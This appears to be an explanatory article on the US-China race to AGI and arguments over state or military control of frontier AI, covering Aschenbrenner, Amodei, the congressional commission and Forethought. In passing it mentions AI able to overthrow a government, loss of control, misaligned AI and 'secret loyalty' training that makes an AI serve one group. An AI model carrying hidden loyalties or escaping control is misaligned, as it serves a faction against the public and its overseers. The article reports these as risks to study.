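# The US–China race to AGI and the pressure for military and intelligence control

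## How rivalry between states could put AGI under military control

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as the most competent humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. The developers closest to building it are in the United States and China. Many officials, executives and researchers think the first country to have AGI could gain a large military and economic lead. That belief gives a government reasons to put AI developers under the direction of its armed forces and intelligence agencies. It also raises the question of what the winner could do with its lead, including whether it could dominate part or all of the world.

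### The main terms

AGI would be broader than older AI tools. A chess program beats every human at chess but can do nothing else, whereas one AGI could both design a computer chip and plan a naval supply operation as well as the best specialists. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that such systems could pursue complex goals on their own over long periods.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or field mice. A superintelligent AI that designed weapons, for instance, might produce plans that the best human engineers could build from but not check.

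AGI could lead quickly to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, in which AI does most AI research and each generation of systems helps build a better one that does the research faster. There are early signs of a speed-up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that the US company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone makes the company's progress 1.7 times as fast. In an intelligence explosion, that multiplier would keep rising.

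Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored in computer files, and anyone who copies the files has the model. A spy would then need only enough computers to run it, rather than the factory needed to build a fighter jet from stolen blueprints. Lifland and colleagues think that if US companies soon train an AI that outperforms human AI researchers, China could probably steal the recipe for training it and perhaps the weights.

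The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination". A country would have this advantage if, for example, it could find and destroy all of its rivals' missile submarines and mobile launchers and shoot down any missiles that survived, because no nuclear threat could then restrain it. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts fear AI could make this possible, while the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would frustrate even a superintelligence.

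Under partial hegemony, one power dominates some regions, domains or states, but at least one rival can still deter it. For example, a country might use AI to control cyberspace and dictate terms to its neighbours, but still not dare to attack a nuclear-armed opponent. The distinction between partial and total hegemony is important to the case for racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that losing the race would be much less bad if AGI brought less than a decisive advantage, because the other nations could hold out, at least jointly, and might eventually catch up.

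### "Super Intelligence" as a government label

Since September 2026 the US government has used a very similar term for much more ordinary systems. On 29 September President Donald Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that the order applies to federal agencies' letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Existing regulations and contracts stay as they are. The president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term, and in the meantime it covers exactly what federal law already called AI. That law covers any "machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people have set, which would seem to include an email spam filter.

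*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the State and Energy Departments still use both "artificial intelligence" and "Super Intelligence", sometimes on the same page. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Spelling usually shows which sense a writer means, since the industry writes "superintelligence" and the administration writes "Super Intelligence". The administration's Super Intelligence Task Force, under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, deals with AI in general, so its name is not evidence that anyone in government has a machine that outthinks all humans.

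### Where the idea came from

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom set out the idea of a decisive strategic advantage and considered how the first project to reach superintelligence might come to dominate the world. Scholars of international relations were slow to take this up. Rendall and colleagues find that the field's writing on AI and war dealt overwhelmingly with narrow AI, meaning systems confined to particular domains.

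The idea entered the US policy debate in 2024, when the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published a widely read essay on it and a congressional commission called for a government programme to reach AGI first. The US government has since adopted the language of racing. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, and in September 2026 Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

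### From belief to military control

This belief could lead to military control of AGI in five steps. Each step depends on a condition being true, or on a government believing it is.

1. A government comes to believe that AGI decides who holds power. For that, AGI has to look feasible soon, since few leaders would reorganise an industry around something decades away. It also has to look convertible into armed strength. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the expected route: AGI automates most labour, large groups of AGI systems speed up research and economic growth, and the country with the richer economy and better technology fields the stronger military.

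2. The government fears that a rival will get there first. The rival has to be near enough to win, and it has to be trying, or seem likely to try. Its victory also has to look dangerous. The usual fear in the United States is that an authoritarian state would use AGI to make its own rule worldwide and permanent.

3. The government wants speed, secrecy and assured access. Speed keeps it ahead, secrecy stops the rival from copying the weights, and assured access means that no company can withhold the model in a crisis. None of this calls for state direction unless companies left to themselves would fall short somewhere. Officials may conclude that they would if a developer has weak security, say, or refuses certain military work.

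4. The government presses developers to accept military and intelligence direction. It needs leverage over them, such as contracts or legal powers, and agencies competent to use what they obtain. The developers have to give way, whether from conviction or because refusal costs too much.

5. The rival's leaders see what has happened and do the same. They have to notice the change, read it as a threat, and have the engineers and computing power to respond. If they do, the first government has better grounds for its fear at step 2 than it had at the start.

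The chain depends on what policymakers believe about AGI, so it could put a model under military control even if AGI turned out to confer no great advantage. However, Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, in which case the chain would stop at step 1. They also judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", which would make American fears at step 2 premature.

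### The security dilemma

The fifth step is an example of what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, in which measures that one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe and provoke a response. If the United States moved a company's model weights to a guarded military site purely to protect them from spies, officials in Beijing would see the US military taking possession of the best American AI. They could not tell whether the purpose was protection or preparation for an attack, and a prudent planner would assume the latter.

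Governments' relative strength is harder to judge in AI than in older weapons such as aircraft and missiles, which inspectors can count. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is hard to count and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments can look at the same systems and disagree about who is ahead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the prisoner's dilemma from game theory to set out the reasoning of those who favour racing. The first number in each cell is the payoff to country A, and the second is the payoff to country B. The sizes of the payoffs are arbitrary, and only their ranking matters.

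| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture, and the result depends heavily on the 4, the reward for racing alone. If the dangers of hurried development reduce it to below 3, each country does best by holding back when its rival does too. Each would still race if it expected the other to, but only out of fear, and believable reassurance could stop them both. Reassurance achieves nothing in the original table, because a country does best by racing even when it knows its rival will hold back.

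### Who is building it, and how soon it might arrive

A frontier developer is a company or institute that trains the most capable AI models of its time. In the United States the leaders are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. China has a wider field, which Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, calls a "rotating cast of dozens". DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot are among the best known. The size of the gap between the two countries depends on the measure. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cites estimates by the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence that Chinese models trailed in performance by 6% in June 2026, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the gap at about 3%. Estimates in months make the gap look wider.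 A Mozilla report put China's open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, four months behind the US frontier, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that the lag could reach nine months as US export controls and other pressures take hold. A few points on a test can represent a lot of work, and none of these figures measures military usefulness.

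Forecasts of AGI made in late 2026 differ by more than a decade, partly because they predict different events. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Three days later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. In a debate on 27 November, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about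 a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces better-than-expert AI before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, put the chance of such an explosion by then above 50%. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, doubts that the current path leads to general superintelligence. He expects models to become superhuman engineers within a few years without becoming "dramatically different in nature".

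The recent record favours the shorter estimates but doesn't settle the matter. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that professional forecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said in early December that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity", as Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. If a government finds the shorter estimates credible, that may be enough for step 1 of the chain.

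### Five things called "control"

People who argue over government control of AI often mean different things by it. The term covers at least five arrangements, and a government can have some of them without the others.

| Kind of control | What the government can do | What it may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Use or test the model, perhaps before the public can | A say over anyone else's use |
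| Priority in use | Have its own work run first when computing power is short | A say over release, or over other customers in quiet times |
| Release authority | Decide whether the developer may offer the model, and to whom | A copy of its own |
| Custody of weights | Hold the model itself, and decide who uses that copy and for what | Power over the developer's own copy and its next model |
| Ownership | Appoint the managers and direct the company | The skill to run it well |

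A US intelligence agency already has early access to new AI models. Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes a voluntary framework under which the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, tests new models against a secret benchmark to decide which count as frontier models. Because the framework is voluntary, it gives the NSA no legal power to keep a model off the market.

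In a crisis over Taiwan, priority might mean that the Pentagon's computing jobs run immediately while those of banks and hospitals wait. With release authority, officials could forbid a company to sell its newest model abroad, or at all. Custody would put the model's weights on a classified military network, where officers could run it without the developer's permission or safeguards. The state could gain ownership by purchase or seizure, or by founding its own laboratory.

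A military that held an AGI model's weights and could veto any release would direct the model's most important uses, even if private shareholders owned all of the company that trained it. Writers on the subject use the term "soft nationalization" for a gradual increase in state control over companies that remain privately owned. In a state-run project, by contrast, a single government-directed programme builds AGI from the start.

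## The case for a state-run project to build AGI first

Supporters of a state-run project believe that AGI is only a few years away and will give decisive military power to whoever gets it first. They think nobody would be safe if that were an authoritarian state. They also argue that private companies cannot protect such a system from foreign spies and have no right to command it, so the US government must take charge of building it.

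Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays published in June 2024. He had worked at OpenAI until the company fired him and, as Axios noted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he is also an AI investor. *IV. The Project*, the essay on government, describes its main claim as "not normative, but descriptive", and predicts that the national security agencies will take over AGI development by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner compares this to March 2020, when American officials went within weeks from dismissing Covid to shutting down the country and spending trillions of dollars. He thinks a frightening demonstration, such as an AI helping a novice make a biological weapon, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside a leading laboratory could cause a similar shift on AGI.

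### A near and decisive technology

Aschenbrenner predicted that AI would beat people with PhDs at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026, start to automate software engineering and other office work widely by 2027 or 2028, and reach superintelligence by about 2030. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that these dates rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Progress since then has been faster than most forecasters expected, which supports Aschenbrenner more than his doubters.

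Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as his example of how a lead in technology can decide a war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet an American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, sensors and stealth. He then argues that billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, each year of lead would be worth at least ten years of ordinary progress, so a lead of two or three years in superintelligence would be comparable to the coalition's lead over Iraq.

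Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome those too. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage them, and robot factories would turn out thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He writes that even a few months' lead might be enough after a rapid intelligence explosion, because superhuman hacking could shut down an opposing military before anyone had built new weapons. This is the most speculative part of the argument, and he concedes that practical frictions and the unknown limits of science could slow progress. If China's deterrent survived, the United States would gain partial hegemony at most.

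### Why the winner's form of government matters

Past dictators had to worry that their own soldiers and police would turn on them. With superintelligence, Aschenbrenner argues, a ruler could replace both with robots that obey one person, and could use AI to check every citizen for disloyalty. Coups and uprisings would no longer threaten the regime, so it could last indefinitely. He cites the Chinese Communist Party's detention of a million Uyghurs, its suppression of Hong Kong and its mass surveillance as reasons to fear what it would do with such power, though he admits he does not know its intentions.

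He bases this premise on uncertainty about which values are right, not on the superiority of American values. He therefore wants societies to remain able to experiment and correct their mistakes, which a permanent global dictatorship would prevent. An American government with a perfectly obedient robot army would also be dangerous at home, so the premise supports a state-run project only if Congress and the courts can still restrain it.

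### Why supporters do not trust companies with AGI

Aschenbrenner doubts that a private company could protect model weights from a state that made stealing them its top intelligence priority. Protecting them would take extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, work inside secure government rooms, and physical protection for the data centres. Much of this can come only from a government. He considers security almost enough reason for the project by itself, since any lead would vanish as soon as Chinese spies copied the weights.

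Harris and Harris (2025) conclude in *America's Superintelligence Project* that all the US frontier laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has spies or hackers inside them. The two, who run Gladstone AI, spent a year investigating and interviewed more than 100 people, including laboratory staff, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. Laboratory insiders said that foreign states regularly stole the weights of leading models, and staff at one company joked that they worked for "the leading Chinese AI lab". A large fraction of the laboratories' researchers are Chinese nationals, and Beijing is known to use family and financial ties to recruit sources. Data centres also depend on Chinese components that could hide tools for surveillance or sabotage, and moving production to the United States would take years.

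National security professionals told Harris and Harris how the race could end. An American company would get close to superintelligence, and China would copy what it needed and quietly sabotage the company's further work. A Chinese company would then finish building it. Harris and Harris write that until the laboratories are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose".

Much of this comes from anonymous interviews, and Harris and Harris blacked out parts of the published version. The public cases they cite are serious. Chinese hackers sent phishing emails to OpenAI employees, a former Google engineer passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, and a state-backed group obtained a Microsoft key that opened customers' encrypted data. But none of these cases involved the theft of a frontier model's weights, and Harris and Harris accept that most labs have tightened security somewhat since early 2024.

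Their point about incentives requires less proof. One former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company's leaders expected at most a minor penalty for weak security, whereas strengthening it could make them lose the race. If that is right, companies will spend too little on security whether or not anyone has already stolen model weights.

More recent evidence concerns a different kind of leak. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities "extracted from American models". The usual method, distillation, is to ask a model many questions and train another model on the answers. This requires only access to the product, not a spy or a copy of the weights. Locking the weights in a military facility would not prevent it unless the government also kept the model off the market, in which case the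 companies would lose their customers.

Strict vetting could also hurt the project by excluding many of the researchers it needs. The House Select Committee on China heard both sides of this issue in June 2026, when some witnesses said that decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, while others cautioned against broad anti-China measures (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*).

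The remaining objection to companies is about legitimacy. Aschenbrenner argues that if superintelligence is a weapon, leaving it with a chief executive is like giving that person the nuclear arsenal, and the executive might even be able to overthrow the government. He says democracies have controlled dangerous weapons for centuries through constitutions, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders, whereas AI companies' special governance arrangements "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means OpenAI, which took Sam Altman back within days of its board dismissing him in November 2023. This argument would hold even if a company had perfect security, but it calls for public authority over how people use the system, which a government could have without building the system itself.

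### How a lead could buy time for safety

Aschenbrenner also thinks a state-run project would be safer. He expects that during the intelligence explosion, researchers will at times no longer understand what their systems are doing and will need to stop and check. Whether they can stop depends on their lead. With a two-year lead, the United States could pause for six months and still be 18 months ahead. With a two-month lead, the same pause would leave it four months behind, so it would almost certainly press on. A single project could also decide to pause by itself, whereas competing companies would first have to agree to pause.

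Aschenbrenner considers a treaty with China a poor substitute. Cold War arms control left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. With AGI, a few months of cheating might bring a decisive advantage, and he thinks the temptation would be too great for any agreement to last.

An American president would face the same temptation, however. A government that believes a few months could decide who dominates the world has a strong reason to keep its lead rather than use it for safety checks. The lead may also be too short for those checks, since four months, or even nine, is much closer to Aschenbrenner's bad case than to his good one. Supporters can reply that the gap is narrow because American companies leak secrets, and that a secure project would widen it. How much it would widen depends on how much of China's progress comes from American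 work.

### What the project would look like

Aschenbrenner imagines a project resembling the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the AI laboratories and the cloud companies. He thinks the army could employ the researchers directly but does not expect it to. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars and confirm the main officials. Close allies would join under a pact like the Quebec Agreement, through which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb. Private firms would develop civilian uses once the initial danger had passed.

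He is "not confident" that the government would do this well. He recalls that in the early days of atomic research, officials gave the physicist Enrico Fermi just $6,000, after months of delay, and ignored a British report that a bomb was inevitable. He takes this as a reason to begin early, since the government would otherwise blunder in halfway through an intelligence explosion.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, endorsed a project five months after his essays appeared. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would get authority to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would also give items in the AI supply chain a "DX Rating", the highest priority for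 Pentagon orders, so a supplier of transformers, for example, would have to fill an order for the AGI project before those of its commercial customers. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report. They did not say who would run the programme or control the finished system and, as Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters, gave no specific investment strategies.

In a January 2025 memo to the president titled *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, called for several "moonshot" programmes in parallel, arguing that AGI depends on more than hardware and that the country could afford more than one attempt. The main project would be a computing cluster on a military base near Washington, which a general would command and the president's AI adviser would supervise. The think tank chose a base because permits and construction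 would go faster there and government agencies would have easy access. A steering committee would report directly to the president, and a national infrastructure bank would attract private money. The National Security Council would prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that other countries had turned against the United States. The memo left open whether to nationalize companies, but a cluster on a military base would give the state custody of at least one system.

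The commission has since moved on to other priorities. It highlighted ten recommendations in its *2025 Report to Congress*. None of the nine public ones calls for an AGI project, and the tenth, on technology competition with China, is classified. The commission proposed a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030, and a rule that would let Chinese customers rent the most advanced American chips through the cloud but not buy them. *Two Loops*, a commission research paper of March 2026, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but focuses on China's open models and the data from its factories.

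The commission issued its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* on 18 November 2026, with 30 recommendations and a focus on AI, chips and data security, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). Over the next two weeks, its members publicly pressed for tighter controls on chip exports, according to the commission's list of appearances. They seem to want to slow China down rather than organize an American crash programme.

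### The commission's evidence

When the 2024 report came out, the commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Reuters identified him as an adviser to the head of Palantir, a software company that sells to the military. The nearly 800-page report offers no support for his statement and mentions AGI only where it recommends building it.

The commission's text also contains elementary mistakes. It refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and describes OpenAI, a company, as a model. Its definition of AGI is inconsistent, because it requires systems to be "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" but also to "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first standard is AGI and the second is closer to superintelligence, so Congress could not tell from the text when the programme had succeeded. In June 2026 the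 commission published a glossary for Congress, *A Plain-English Guide to the AI Tech Stack*, which may mean it had recognized the wider problem.

Supporters can fairly answer that the report's poor drafting has no bearing on how near or how powerful AGI is. They also have better evidence than the commission used. The Special Competitive Studies Project names two state-backed bodies that openly aim to build AGI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. It adds that China generated about twice as much electricity as the United States in 2022, which would help it run large data centres. However, two research institutes do not amount to a national race, and Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal.

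Aschenbrenner's argument does not depend on China already racing. He writes about what will happen "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI", and expects the advances that alarm the US government to alarm China's as well. This makes his position harder to refute than Helberg's, but it also means the United States would be starting a crash programme against a rival that might never have launched one.

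### Would China accept defeat?

Aschenbrenner expects the race to end in a bargain. He writes that once it is clear the United States will win, it should promise not to interfere in China's affairs and offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and a ban on the spread of the technology. He thinks China's leaders would have no choice but to negotiate because they would know they had lost.

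Chinese leaders might attack instead of accepting the offer. Aschenbrenner himself warns that the incentives to strike first will be "tremendous", since each side will have only a short time to disable the other's computing clusters before falling permanently behind. He wants to make the offer just as that time is running out for China. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have started wars before to stop a rival from gaining decisive power, and think a nuclear-armed state might also take that risk. If the United States prepared to attack hostile AGI systems, as the Special Competitive Studies Project proposed, Chinese leaders would have another reason not to wait.

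Chinese leaders might also refuse the terms because they could not trust the United States to keep them. If superintelligence can disable China's nuclear weapons, the United States could break its promise a year later with few consequences, and Chinese leaders would know this when they signed. If it cannot, they have much less reason to sign. Aschenbrenner says that the United States did the same with nuclear weapons, offering help with peaceful uses in exchange for limits on their spread. But in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control under the Baruch Plan and the Soviet Union refused. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, with the help of spies inside the Manhattan Project. The two countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, when each could already destroy the other.

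There are reasonable replies to the fear of an attack. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China would strike while its leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction, or that a strike would reliably destroy the American programme. The protected data centres that Aschenbrenner wants would make a strike even less likely to succeed. Supporters can add that Chinese leaders would have much the same reason to fear a superintelligence controlled by an American company, whose buildings would be easier to attack and files easier to steal.

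That last reply assumes that the race will happen anyway. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique of the essays, disputes this. Its central objection is that his forecast is "performative," because telling governments that AGI is a contest for national survival makes them more likely to treat it as one. An early American project would provide security and time if Beijing were going to race regardless, but if the project persuades Beijing to race, it creates much of the danger that its supporters want it to contain.

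## The case for private developers that work with the state

Many people who want the United States to stay ahead of China would rather have several competing companies build AGI than the US government. The government would buy the companies' systems, test them for dangers, help protect them from spies and keep the best chips away from rival countries. Supporters believe this would preserve the American lead without putting such a powerful technology under a single command.

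### Why democracies would need a lead

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is the best-known advocate of this view. In a passage quoted in the critique *The Hopium Wars*, he describes a strategy in which "a coalition of democracies seeks to gain a clear advantage" in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. He had made the broader case for keeping democracies ahead in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*.

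He gave fuller reasons in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where he imagines AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If only one country's military had AI this powerful, he writes, a war between that country and any other would be like one between humans and mice. He is not sure nuclear weapons would protect the weaker side. He argues that only comparably powerful AI could defend against it, and that a country that fell behind during an intelligence explosion might never catch up.

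Aschenbrenner would agree with all of this, but Amodei worries much more than he does about what a democratic government might do with the technology. Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, followed by democracies that lead in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. An elected government could replace disobedient soldiers with a drone army controlled by a handful of people. Amodei would therefore arm democracies with AI except in ways that would make them "more like our autocratic adversaries", which rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He finds autonomous weapons a harder case because they could help to defend Ukraine or Taiwan.

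Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes rules modelled on those for aircraft. Outside experts would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed these tests, but it would not hold the weights or own the company. Amodei thinks AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies".

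The same essay compares a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. Chinese models trail American ones by months, not years, so the comparison does not describe the present gap. Amodei's case relies on chips instead. He thinks China is several years behind in mass-producing the best ones, and that the critical period for building powerful AI will probably fall within those years.

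### Is AGI more like electricity or a bomb?

AGI would have thousands of uses, unlike an atomic bomb, which has one purpose and is bought only by governments. Opponents of a state-run project often compare AGI to electricity. Every tank and missile depends on electric power, but the US military never took over the power companies. It also buys jet engines from private firms and keeps secret only the last stages of production, such as the design of a stealth bomber. On this view, the armed forces could buy the same AGI as everyone else and add their own data, plans and tools on classified networks, which the company's foreign customers would not get.

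This argument is weaker if the main difficulty is building the model. A small team can build useful software around a model in a few months, but training a frontier model takes an enormous number of scarce chips, which makes the weights worth stealing. A model may also need little adaptation to be dangerous. As Patel noted in an April 2026 interview, Anthropic reported that its general-purpose model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and browser. The company withheld it from the public so others could repair the flaws first.

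Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, reject the idea that AGI is a "wonder weapon" that wins simply by existing. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. Drawing on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, they argue that a country's strength depends on how widely it spreads a technology through its economy. A country that kept the first AGI inside a military base could then lose to one whose factories, hospitals and army all used a slightly weaker system.

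They are probably right if the benefits of AGI build up over many years. But if an intelligence explosion gave one side a decisive advantage within months, the use of AGI in hospitals and factories would come too late to matter. Much of the disagreement with Aschenbrenner stems from different expectations about how fast AGI will have these effects.

### Secrecy, trust and competition

Chessen and Martell also think secrecy would reduce public support for the project. By their count, nuclear power has killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years, but Americans distrusted it because they associated it with nuclear weapons. They expect a secret military AGI programme to cause similar distrust, which would slow adoption and lead to excessive regulation. Accidents and high construction costs also held back nuclear power, so the precedent is less clear than they suggest.

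Chessen and Martell instead propose a programme like Apollo. Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4% of national income a year, equivalent to $100 billion today, but Apollo was public and civilian. An AGI version would fund safety research, new power stations and technical approaches that companies neglect. It would also help small businesses adopt AI, as government extension offices helped farmers learn new methods. They think this would alarm Beijing less than a military project. They add that the United States might lose a contest of giant construction projects, since China planned to build 150 nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035.

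However, Apollo was also a race against a rival, and the government chose the goal and directed the work. Copying Apollo would remove the secrecy and the military command, but would not necessarily leave private companies in charge. Openness would also help China learn from the results.

Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, proposed a different model in *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025). Operation Warp Speed was the partnership between the US government and drug companies that produced Covid vaccines within a year. Under Laye's plan, companies would keep building the models while the government set goals and tests, coordinated computing power, funded a few risky projects and protected everyone from spies. The aim would be an AI that does ten years of AI research in one.

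Laye bases the plan partly on a workshop that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy held with six professional forecasters and five policy experts. They doubted that the government could run such a project itself, because nearly all the leading researchers work for a few companies. They also thought those companies were poorly prepared for foreign espionage and needed the government's help. Eleven opinions are too few to settle whether a state-run project is feasible, and Laye gives little support for his certainty that Warp Speed methods would succeed within a year. The vaccine precedent is also imperfect, because drug companies needed guaranteed orders before they would risk building factories, while AI companies already invest huge sums without them. Protection from spies would probably help AI companies more than money would.

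### One project or several?

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, considers how merging the West's AGI developers would affect race pressure, security and the concentration of power.

A merger would end the race between Western companies, although teams inside the merged project might still compete. Its effect on the race with China is harder to predict. By pooling computing power, the project might move faster and gain a longer lead, which it could use to pause for safety checks. But bureaucracy might slow it down, and less competition might mean fewer new ideas. China might respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently, or by blockading Taiwan to try to delay the Americans. Politicians who had promised to beat China would find it hard to order a pause when the project was close to AGI.

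A merger's effect on security is uncertain too. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. It would also be a more tempting target, so China would probably try harder to steal from it and start sooner. Forethought therefore expects a merger to do more to stop weaker thieves, such as terrorist groups, than to stop China. It sees no reason in principle why the government could not protect several companies equally well, or force them to protect themselves. Harris and Harris's interviews suggest that nobody had done this by 2025.

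Forethought opposes a merger because it would concentrate power. A company that keeps its best model to itself loses customers to its competitors, but a single project would have no Western competitors and could keep its most advanced systems to itself. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to discover a "secret loyalty", meaning hidden training that makes an AI serve one person or group. The project would also be closer to the White House than any one of several companies could be, since there is only one president. Congress could require the project to sell access widely and submit to checks, but Forethought asks what would stop it from ignoring those rules once it had enormous power.

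Forethought's "best guess" is that a merger would do more harm than good, though it stresses its uncertainty. It reaches this conclusion partly because it puts the chance of doom from misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) below 10%. Someone who thought the chance was 50% might accept a greater risk of dictatorship for a project that could decide on its own to stop. Forethought also says its answer could change if only a single project could keep its model weights secure, or if regulation failed to restrain competing companies. It thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

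It also disputes Aschenbrenner's prediction that the government will end up running a single project anyway. Rising costs may reduce the number of developers but still leave more than one. For example, if AGI cost $100 billion to train and earned $250 billion, two companies could each train one, share the revenue equally and make a profit of $25 billion each. To stop one company from pulling too far ahead, the government could make it sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model. That would help keep power dispersed, but it would also give spies more places to steal the weights from.

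### The quarrel over atomic bombs

Amodei's strategy depends on denying advanced chips to China. He compares selling them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, called this comparison "lunacy" when Patel put it to him, and said the same reasoning would apply to ordinary processors, memory chips or even electricity. He told students at Stanford that a billion people have Nvidia chips and that he recommends them to his own family, but "I don't advocate atomic bombs to anybody", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*.

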